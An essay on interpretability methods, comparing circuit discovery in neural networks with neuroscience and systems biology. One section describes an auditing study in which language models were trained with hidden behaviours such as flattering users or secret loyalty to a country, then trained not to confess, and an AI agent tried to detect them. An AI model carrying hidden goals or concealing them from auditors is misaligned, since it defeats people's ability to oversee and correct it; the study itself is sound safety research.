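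Language models also make up for some losses as they run. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed individual attention layers, which move information between words, and found that a later layer often partly compensated. This happened even though the model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off and would favor networks with backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found similar effects in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, the smaller units within those layers. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overshot.

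This resembles what happens in the zebrafish, but the fish's cells change which genes are active, while a network's weights stay the same and its later layers apply the same arithmetic to different numbers. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to a step that rescales activations to a standard overall size. When one part is missing, the rescaling makes the contributions of the remaining parts larger. Nobody has fully explained why training produces the rest of the effect.

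Interpretability researchers can save the activations from a normal run, remove a part, and hold everything after it at the saved values so that nothing can compensate. The change in the output is the part's direct effect. Letting the later layers recalculate gives the total effect, and the gap between the two shows how much those layers compensated. Geneticists lack this practical advantage because they cannot hold thousands of other genes at their old levels of activity while removing one.

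Researchers still have to decide what counts as removing a neuron. The simplest method is to set its activation to zero, but zero isn't always neutral. If a neuron's activation normally varies between 5 and 7, zero gives later layers a value well outside that range, which may itself cause any damage that follows. Researchers can instead use the neuron's average activation or patch in its activation from a different input. These methods test slightly different things and can give conflicting results.

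### The larger of two equal signals

A part can also look useless even when nothing has compensated for its removal. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, *a* and *b*, and both are 1.

| Removed | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an output is the maximum of two equal signals, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter, although together they produce all of it. If the output is the minimum instead, removing either signal eliminates it, so each seems wholly responsible. The result of a single removal therefore depends as much on how the parts combine as on the part removed.

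Testing pairs solves the problem here but fails with three equal signals, because removing any two leaves one in place. The number of tests also grows quickly, since *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is about 18 million pairs for yeast's 6,000 genes and 499,500 for a network with 1,000 parts. A computer that runs 1,000 tests a second would finish the network's pairs in just over eight minutes, or in about six days if each pair needed testing on 1,000 different texts.

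Yeast has about 36 billion possible groups of three genes. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalyses two studies that together measured about 450,000 of them, or roughly one in 80,000. According to *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network*, geneticists expect three-gene interactions to outnumber two-gene ones a hundredfold, so they have reason to measure the rest. The same computer could test every group of three in the 1,000-part network in about two days.

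Even a fast computer cannot test every group of parts in a large network if groups can be any size. A set of *n* parts has 2^*n* subsets, counting the empty one. For 40 parts that is about 1.1 trillion, which the computer would need 35 years to test. For 1,000 parts it is about 10^301, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A cleverer method might not need to test every subset. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such methods can exist. It studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks like the one in the exclusive-or example and are also part of most language models.

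One of the main problems Adolfi and colleagues studied is finding sufficient circuits. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. The whole network always meets this definition, so researchers look for a small circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even when it only has to match the network on a single input. A method that did this quickly for every network, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would also lead to quick solutions for a huge range of other problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such solutions exist. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is probably harder still.

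Accepting an approximate answer does not generally make the smallest circuit easier to find, since under standard assumptions no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of its size. Keeping the network shallow does not help either. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

Some easier problems are still useful. Researchers can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, because this only takes recordings. They can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output on a given input and has at least one neuron it cannot do without. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and is known to need that neuron. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000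 tests.

The circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, and the result depends on the order in which parts are removed. If two signals, *a* and *b*, are equal, removing either one first leaves a circuit consisting of the other. Either circuit is a correct answer, but it doesn't reveal the signal that was removed. Researchers see this in language models too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the possibility of finding several distinct circuits for one behaviour as perhaps the greatest challenge in this kind of research.

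Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the mixed record of automated methods. A well-known method from Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes one component at a time as long as the output barely changes. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which are often interesting, but it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit. A circuit that matches the network on the researchers' test inputs may also fail on others. Newer methods reduce the computation required. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) works out when its method needs less computation than a leading one that relies on interventions. This reduction does not contradict the proofs, because finding an approximate circuit is an easier problem.

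### What a worst case implies for real networks

These worst-case results show that any quick method would fail on some networks, but they don't show that training produces such networks. Many practical scheduling and chip-design problems belong to equally hard classes, yet engineers routinely solve large examples because real cases have structure that a program can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input version of the problem into a form that existing solvers accept.

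They doubt that real networks are so easy to analyse, because current methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour. This is some evidence, but the methods might also disagree because they define removal differently or because a behaviour has several circuits. Nobody has yet shown how hard typical trained networks are to analyse.

The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, calls the barriers "insurmountable", which is a stronger claim than the proofs support. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, and they recommend looking for questions that are both useful and quick to answer. The results are most discouraging for anyone who wants a guarantee about every possible input.

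The mathematical difficulty is no reason to think that networks are harder to understand than brains. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), an earlier study of biological networks, found that a similar difficulty would remain even if neuroscientists overcame all their practical obstacles. Better access removes the practical obstacles for interpretability researchers, so they face only the mathematical one, while biologists face both.

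### Crediting the wrong part

Besides missing parts that matter, researchers can wrongly conclude from an intervention that a part is responsible for a behaviour. *Trading places* calls this a localisation illusion, and warns neuroscientists that they usually assume if stimulating some neurons changes a behaviour, those neurons are responsible for it.

Suppose a network's output is *r* + *q*, where *r* and *q* are neurons. On real text, *r* is 1 for French and 0 for English, and *q* is always 0, so the output depends only on *r*. A third neuron, *p*, is also 1 for French and 0 for English, but nothing later in the network uses it.

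Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum *p* + *q* represents French, because it is 1 for French text and 0 for English. To test this, the researcher raises the sum to 1 on an English text by adding 0.5 to each neuron. The output rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the value for French. This seems to confirm the idea, but the output rose only because the experiment activated *q*, a neuron that real text never activates.

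Setting both *p* and *q* to zero on a French text would leave the output at 1, which should make the researcher suspicious. It would not settle the matter, because a network with two equal signals can also survive the loss of one. Recording helps more, because it shows that *q* is zero on every real text, so the experiment created a situation that never occurs with real text.

Neuroscientists have a related problem, because temporarily silencing a brain area can exaggerate its role in a behavior. Otchy and colleagues reported in 2015 that temporarily silencing a rat's motor cortex severely disrupted a movement it had learned, yet rats recovered the same skill after permanently losing that area. Experiments on songbirds suggested an explanation, since suddenly silencing one brain area disturbed a second area that controls song, and the second area returned to normal within days.

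Editing can mislead in the same way. According to *Trading places*, researchers can change a network's output in a specific way by altering weights outside the part their tests identified as responsible. A successful edit therefore shows one place where people can control a behaviour, but the network may normally produce that behaviour elsewhere. Finding such a place may be enough to correct a wrong answer, but not to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input, because that depends on the computation the network actually uses.

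## Testing the methods on machines already understood

Researchers who credit the wrong neuron with a behaviour may never find out, because nobody knows the right answer. One way to catch such mistakes is to try the method on a machine that people already understand. If the method gives a wrong or useless answer there, researchers have reason to doubt its answers about a brain or a language model.

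### The radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) applied this idea to biology. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and was puzzled that biologists seemed to understand it less as they learned more facts about it. A school mathematics teacher had once recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined how biologists would try to repair his broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

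The biologists would first raise money to buy many identical working radios. They would open them and sort the parts by shape, colour and size. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and note which damage stopped the music. One team would find that a long extendable object is essential and name it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that some radios play without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps would argue until someone discovered a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The two objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists' experiments don't reveal this.

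Their finished catalogue would help them repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part would look wrong. It would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since tuning changes neither a part's appearance nor its connections. Biologists have the same trouble with a diagram that shows one gene repressing another but not how strongly.

Lazebnik blamed the way biologists describe things. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the value of every component, and another engineer can spot familiar units in it, such as an amplifier. A biologist's diagram typically has the protein they study in the middle, with arrows to everything else. Lazebnik wanted biologists to learn a formal language like the one engineers use. Some people thought cells were too complex for this, but Lazebnik replied that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely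 to work better on a complex one.

A neural network's weights and architecture describe it exactly in standard mathematical terms, which is half of what Lazebnik wanted. But this description doesn't label any part by its function. Radio engineers can recognise an amplifier because other engineers designed and named it.

The biologists' attempt to fix the radio was also only a thought experiment, so Lazebnik invented their failure as well as their methods. There was a real radio, but it stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was lost.

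### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually ran the experiment, on a more complicated machine. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had already dissolved the casing, photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games, and Jonas and Kording used three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They could record every transistor in the simulation and disable any of them.

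Engineers know how this chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would reveal any of this organisation.

They first damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the damaged transistor's job while starting up. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong is therefore not a "Donkey Kong transistor", and testing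 a fourth game could change the list of transistors that only Donkey Kong needs.

The other methods also found patterns, many of them much like those in brains.

| Method | Result on the chip | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into types by their wiring | Several apparent types, including one that stores information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
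| Tuning curves, which compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | These transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the whole group did not | The pattern gives little idea of what any transistor does |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
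| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Dimensionality reduction, which summarises all the transistors with a few patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The patterns do not show how the chip processes an instruction |

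The last result is the most encouraging, since the clock and the read-write signal are real and important. But Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals they already knew about, and neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too confidently from chips to brains. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors do, brains do much more in parallel, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. The games were also a poor choice for isolating functions. They would have learned more from damaging transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. A theory that led them to look for an adder would also have helped. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches the field was using.

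### What the critics would have done instead

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that Jonas and Kording, who simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, did not really study behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues think even a full recording of a game in play would not have helped without a hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer copying the machine would begin by noting where things appear on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and would then ask how the chip helps produce all this.

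Barn owls locate sounds in the dark partly by the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that a brain could do this by sending signals from the two ears along paths with different delays, with certain neurons responding only when both signals arrived together. Biologists later found that owls' brains largely work this way. Gerbils have the same problem but solve it differently, so analyzing the task helped researchers decide what to look for but did not let them predict what they would find.

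This advice suits the owl better than the chip, because Donkey Kong's rules are in the game's program, and the same chip could run a different program, such as a spreadsheet. Someone who studied the game closely might work out the program and still know little about the chip. Making the chip repeat one operation, as Jonas and Kording suggest, seems more promising.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, the neuroscientist Tyler Benster proposes adding a method that Jonas and Kording didn't try, which is to control the inputs of a single transistor and watch its output. This would soon show that the transistor is a switch. The same experiment on a handful of transistors would reveal logic gates, and on a larger group it would reveal an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, these results could give a description an engineer would accept. This should work on a chip because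 engineers built it from modules inside modules. Benster points out that nobody knows whether brains have such a hierarchy, and nobody knows whether large neural networks do either.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the neuroscientists' mistake by laying "correlation maps" over systems they do not understand. Its examples include activation patching, which replaces a part's activations with those from another input. Patching is an intervention rather than a correlation, because the researcher changes something and observes the effect. But damaging a transistor is also an intervention, and it still wrongly suggested that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The chip comparison is therefore a good reason to test interpretability methods, though it doesn't show that they fail.

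### Networks that contain a known circuit

The best place to test a method for neural networks is a neural network, because a method could fail on a chip for reasons that don't apply to networks. *Tracr*, a tool from 2023, converts a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Researchers can then test methods on a network whose procedure they know exactly.

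Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these converted networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. A method that works on them could easily fail on a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues instead train networks to contain a known circuit. They run the known program on one input, but replace one of its intermediate results with the value from a second input. They make the same swap in the part of the network assigned to that intermediate result, and training penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. An earlier version of the method used only this swap, which allowed other parts of the network to do some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in parts that should not affect the output, and penalise any change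 in it. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on inputs held back from training.

Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 come from converted programs, and one contains a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went out, Bob gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once.

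Gupta and colleagues used the main 16 networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues' method, which removes one component at a time, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. Conmy and colleagues' own comparison of the two had been less conclusive. A quick method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did badly, but a refined version was competitive with Conmy and colleagues' method.

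There is some evidence that these results apply to ordinary networks. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a method had rejected, accuracy changed in their networks much as it did in normally trained ones. The converted networks matched less closely. But each network in the collection does only one task, so it has too few features for superposition. The collection therefore can't show whether sparse autoencoders find the right features.

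### Models with a secret

Other researchers plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and test whether an investigator can find it. They know which behaviour they planted, but not which circuit produces it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

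The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, without looking inside the model.

Tools that read or change a model's activations did less well. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. A tool meant to push activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

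These scores depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigating agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes couldn't tell the evidence from noise or turn it into a guess. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

### Networks trained to be readable

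Researchers can also train a network to be simple enough for people to check its circuits by hand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models that write Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

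They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when they replaced all other activations with average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes quotation marks in Python, which allows single or double quotes around text but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. Early in the model, one neuron becomes active at either kind of quote, and another has a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones. A later part uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

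Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It measures the average number of opening brackets per token, or piece of text, and compares this with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens scores 0.1 and correctly gets one closing bracket. A nested list with two in ten scores 0.2 and correctly gets two. But a nested list with two in 40 scores 0.05 and wrongly gets one.

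Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made it. They also made the model wrongly close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. These successful predictions are much better evidence for the circuit than a diagram is, because the team had not used such cases to find it.

A later replication found other circuits less trustworthy. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". There is no reason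 to think the model had learned this task, so the pruning probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

The replication also used sentences such as "when Leo was late, Mia called", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence used to find the circuit had one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. For "when Leo was late, Peter called", the first method gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model usually got such sentences right, so it must have been using the first name, but the pruning often found a circuit that used only the second.

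The replication replaced the removed parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and this may have made the problem worse. The replication's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse models in general. The bracket circuit is better supported because it correctly predicted what the complete model would do.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They remove a single weight, find where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

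recovery = 1 − (*E*rule − *E*full) / (*E*removed − *E*full)

Here *E*full is the complete model's prediction error, *E*removed is its error without the weight, and *E*rule is its error with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If these are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.02, the recovery is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8, so the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect on the error. They count a rule as a success if its recovery is at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25, and the rule applies to at most half of the text.

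On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that reliably passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. In two ordinary models, only 1.5% and 0.4% did. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no rule that passes. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### When many explanations fit

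An explanation that passes the usual tests may be only one of thousands that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is. They then searched for every explanation that would pass those tests. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be labeled as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with their activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

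Méloux and colleagues also started with a procedure and looked for the neurons that carry it out. They tested only two procedures and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. A match counted as perfect only if changing a value in the procedure always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

The small exclusive-or network whose output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ shows how this can happen. When one input is 1, *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0. When both are 1, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1. One explanation is that *h*₁ counts the inputs that are 1 and *h*₂ corrects the total when both are. Another is that *h*₁ means "or", *h*₂ means "and", and the output means "or, but not and". Both explanations fit all four possible combinations of inputs.

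To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could set both inputs to 1 and then lower *h*₁ from 2 to 1. If *h*₁ means "or", it is still true, so the output should stay at 0. If *h*₁ is a count, the output should fall to 1 − 2 = −1, which is what happens. But a researcher who treats every output below one half as "false" would count 0 and −1 as the same result, so both explanations would pass the test.

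The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because language models do many tasks. These networks are tiny, so the figures may not apply to a language model. But the problem also appeared in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

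Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with living neurons. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, connected a Lego robot to a large network of neurons from the cortex, grown in a dish. Signals from the robot's two ultrasonic sensors stimulated the neurons at one of two sites, depending on which side the nearest obstacle was on. A program worked out the side from the order in which eight of the neurons first fired, then steered the robot away. The robot avoided obstacles perfectly.

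The team then imagined a neuroscientist who doesn't know about the program and suspects that the total firing over time carries the information, regardless of which neurons fire. They trained a classifier to test this idea, and it identified the correct side about 90% of the time on new data. Many neuroscientists would accept such a result, but the robot never used the total. A probe may likewise find information in a language model that the model does not use.

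Marom and colleagues were arguing about what recordings can show, but an intervention could have exposed the mistake. If someone had scrambled the firing order in the data while keeping the total the same, the robot would have started hitting things. This kind of experiment is easy to run on an artificial network, but Méloux and colleagues' results show that interventions can also leave several explanations consistent with the evidence.

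Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. But the two pronoun circuits agreed on every sentence used to find them and disagreed on sentences with two men or two women, so predictions about new sentences depend on which circuit is right.

### From built examples to trained ones

A method that fails on a network with a known circuit probably needs more work. Success is harder to interpret, and Lindsay (2022) gives two reasons in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Researchers who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. People also build test cases from mechanisms they can already imagine, so the methods that do best may be those that find simple, familiar mechanisms, while a trained network could be using something else.

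Lindsay recommends testing neuroscience's methods on ordinary trained networks, even though nobody knows how those networks work. A researcher would use the method to form a hypothesis, then run a new experiment that could prove it wrong. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a test of this kind. The result also held for ordinary models of similar ability that nobody had trained to be readable, which made mistakes on long nested lists too.

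Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of an opening quote from double to single and translated this change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with a single quote. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

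*AuditBench* shows that an agent's success at finding a hidden behaviour can depend heavily on how researchers planted it. With its best tool, the agent found the behaviour 86.6% of the time in models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The same tool helped only modestly with models that had learned from conversations, and hardly at all when these also had the stronger training. A high score on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the agent would find one that emerged by accident.

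The computation required also limits how capable the readable networks can become. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. They hope that circuits in small sparse models are also common in large ordinary ones. But they think it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case practice on simple circuits would not prepare researchers to understand those models.

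## Whether design, evolution or training makes a system understandable

Another, more general argument is that trained networks may have no simple description because nobody designed their internals to be understandable. Nobody designed living things either, so biology is a good place to test this argument.

### The engineer who refused

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in a review of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, describes a biologist who evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly mutates candidate designs and keeps the best ones. The biologist printed out the circuit and asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused because the circuit was "not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought this was the basic problem of biology. In the biologist's view, evolution connects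 parts at random, so people can take an organism apart or simulate it but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

The engineer may have been right about that circuit, and Adrian Thompson had similar trouble with an evolved chip. In general, though, design is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be understandable. A few equations predict how the planets move, although nobody designed the solar system, and people who write malicious software often scramble the code so that nobody can follow it. Design makes a system readable when the designers want separate parts with known functions, as with Deep Blue. Whether people can understand a system without a designer depends on whether the process that made it leaves patterns they can find.

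### Forty genes that regulate themselves

Alon's book was a major reason Wentworth stopped agreeing with the biologist. Alon argues that "biological systems contain an inherent simplicity", and begins with a map of which genes control which in *E. coli*. The map has 424 nodes and 519 links.

In the real network, 40 genes regulate themselves. Placing the 519 links at random would produce about 1.2 such genes (519/424), because each link would have a 1 in 424 chance of ending at the gene where it started.

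Alon also counts feed-forward loops, in which gene X controls gene Y, and both X and Y control gene Z. There are about 424³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and a random network has any particular link with probability 519/424². The expected number of loops is therefore

424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

Alon calculates that a random network would have 1.7 feed-forward loops on average, while the real *E. coli* network has 42. Since each of the three links in a loop can activate or repress, there are eight types of loop. Two of them make up 80% of the loops in *E. coli*.

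The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it spreads the links evenly over the genes. In real cells a few regulators control many genes, and shuffling the links while keeping each gene's number of links the same would produce more loops by chance. But biologists can also work out what the loops do, which gives them another reason to think the loops are useful.

### How a feed-forward loop ignores a brief signal

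Suppose a signal switches on X at once, and X then starts the production of Y. Gene Z needs both X and Y, and it responds only when Y has reached half its maximum level. Suppose also that the cell loses half of its stock of Y every 30 minutes. With steady production, the level of Y after *t* minutes is

Y = Y_max × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30))

After 10 minutes, Y is at 21% of its maximum. If the signal ends then, Z never switches on. After 30 minutes, Y reaches 50% and Z starts. If the signal lasts an hour, Z is active for the second half and stops as soon as X does. The loop therefore responds only to long signals, after a delay, and switches off immediately when they end. A cell with this loop doesn't waste protein on a food that appears for only a few minutes.

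If Y represses Z instead of activating it, the loop produces a pulse, because Z starts immediately and stops once enough Y has built up. A biologist who finds either version of the loop in an unfamiliar part of the network can make a good first guess about what it does, although the exact behaviour depends on the strengths of the links.

### Few designs survive noise

Alon's other main argument is about noise. A cell has to sense its surroundings even though its number of receptors, the proteins that detect outside signals, varies by chance. Suppose the receptors switch on a messenger molecule inside the cell and something else switches it off at a fixed rate. A cell with 20% more receptors than average would then have a 20% higher ratio of active to inactive messenger, as if the signal were stronger.

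Some cells avoid this because the same receptors switch the messenger both on and off, which looks wasteful. If there are *R* receptors, they activate the messenger at a rate of *aR* × (inactive messenger) and deactivate it at a rate of *bR* × (active messenger). These rates are equal when

active/inactive = *aR*/*bR* = *a*/*b*

The number of receptors cancels out. What remains depends on *a* and *b*, which change with the fraction of receptors that have detected the signal.

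In another such case Wentworth describes, a group searched by brute force for chemical systems that could reliably lay out an animal's body plan. Only a few small regions of the possible settings worked, and all of them used a similar mechanism. If few designs can do a job reliably, evolution is likely to arrive at one of them, and a person who studies the job may arrive at the same one. This argument is a better reason for optimism than the motif counts, but it applies only to systems that have to work despite noise.

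### Were these the easy cases?

A textbook mostly contains mechanisms that somebody has understood, so its examples can't show how common such mechanisms are. The map of *E. coli* may be biased too. It has only 424 nodes for a bacterium with about 4,500 genes, so many genes are missing even if some nodes stand for several neighbouring ones. Complicated connections are probably harder to detect than simple ones, which would make the known part of the network look tidier than the whole.

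This objection is strong against treating the textbook cases as typical, but weaker against the motif counts. Suppose biologists have found a random half of the links. They would see a feed-forward loop only if they had found all three of its links, so they would see an eighth of the real loops. But the number expected by chance would also fall to an eighth, because it depends on the cube of the number of links. The ratio of 42 to 1.7 would therefore stay about the same, unless biologists were much better at finding links that belong to these loops. Such a bias is more plausible for genes that regulate themselves, since a biologist who studies a regulator may well check its own gene first.

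The objection is strongest against another of Alon's observations, that the network looks like a tree, where most genes have a single regulator and longer feedback loops are almost absent. Every new link could add a second regulator or close a loop, so a fuller map would probably look more tangled.

The motifs also cover only part of the network. The 42 feed-forward loops use at most 126 links, three each, and the 40 self-regulating genes bring the total to at most 166, about a third of the network's links. Alon also describes larger patterns, but a network can be full of familiar small circuits and still be hard to understand as a whole. The counts refute the claim that evolution leaves no readable structure, but they don't measure how much of an organism is readable. Biologists still have hundreds of genes in *E. coli* to explain.

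### When evolution produces modules

A large system is much easier to understand if it consists of modules, which are groups of parts with many links to one another and few to the rest of the system. A system of 100 parts has about 10^30 possible subsets. If the parts form ten independent modules of ten, a researcher can study each module separately and has only about 10,000 subsets to consider in total.

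Organisms are modular at many scales, from parts of proteins to organs. This puzzled biologists, because simulated evolution usually produces non-modular solutions. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains that these solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually slightly better. Even if a simulation starts with a modular design, there is almost always a mutation that links two modules and raises fitness, so the modules disappear.

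In 2005 Kashtan and Alon found a way to keep modules in evolved circuits. They evolved logic circuits to decide whether *x* differs from *y* and *w* differs from *z*, switching the "and" to "or" or back every 20 generations. A fixed goal typically produced a compact circuit of 10 logic gates without clear modules. The changing goal produced 11 gates in three modules, one for each comparison and one to combine the results. After each switch, evolution only had to rewire the third module. The circuits also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations than under a fixed goal, and the advantage was greater for harder goals.

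The 2009 model shows why this works. Suppose a system computes *ax* + *by*, and evolution adjusts *a* and *b*. The output should be 1 when both inputs are 1, so any pair with *a* + *b* = 1 succeeds. Large values incur a penalty of *a*² + *b*². The modular solution, which uses only *x*, has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, giving a penalty of 1. The mixed solution, with *a* and *b* both at ½, has a penalty of only ½, so evolution favors it.

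Now suppose the goal sometimes changes to producing an output of 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, which requires *a* − *b* = 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 meets both goals, so switching between the goals drives the system to the modular solution, even though neither goal alone would.

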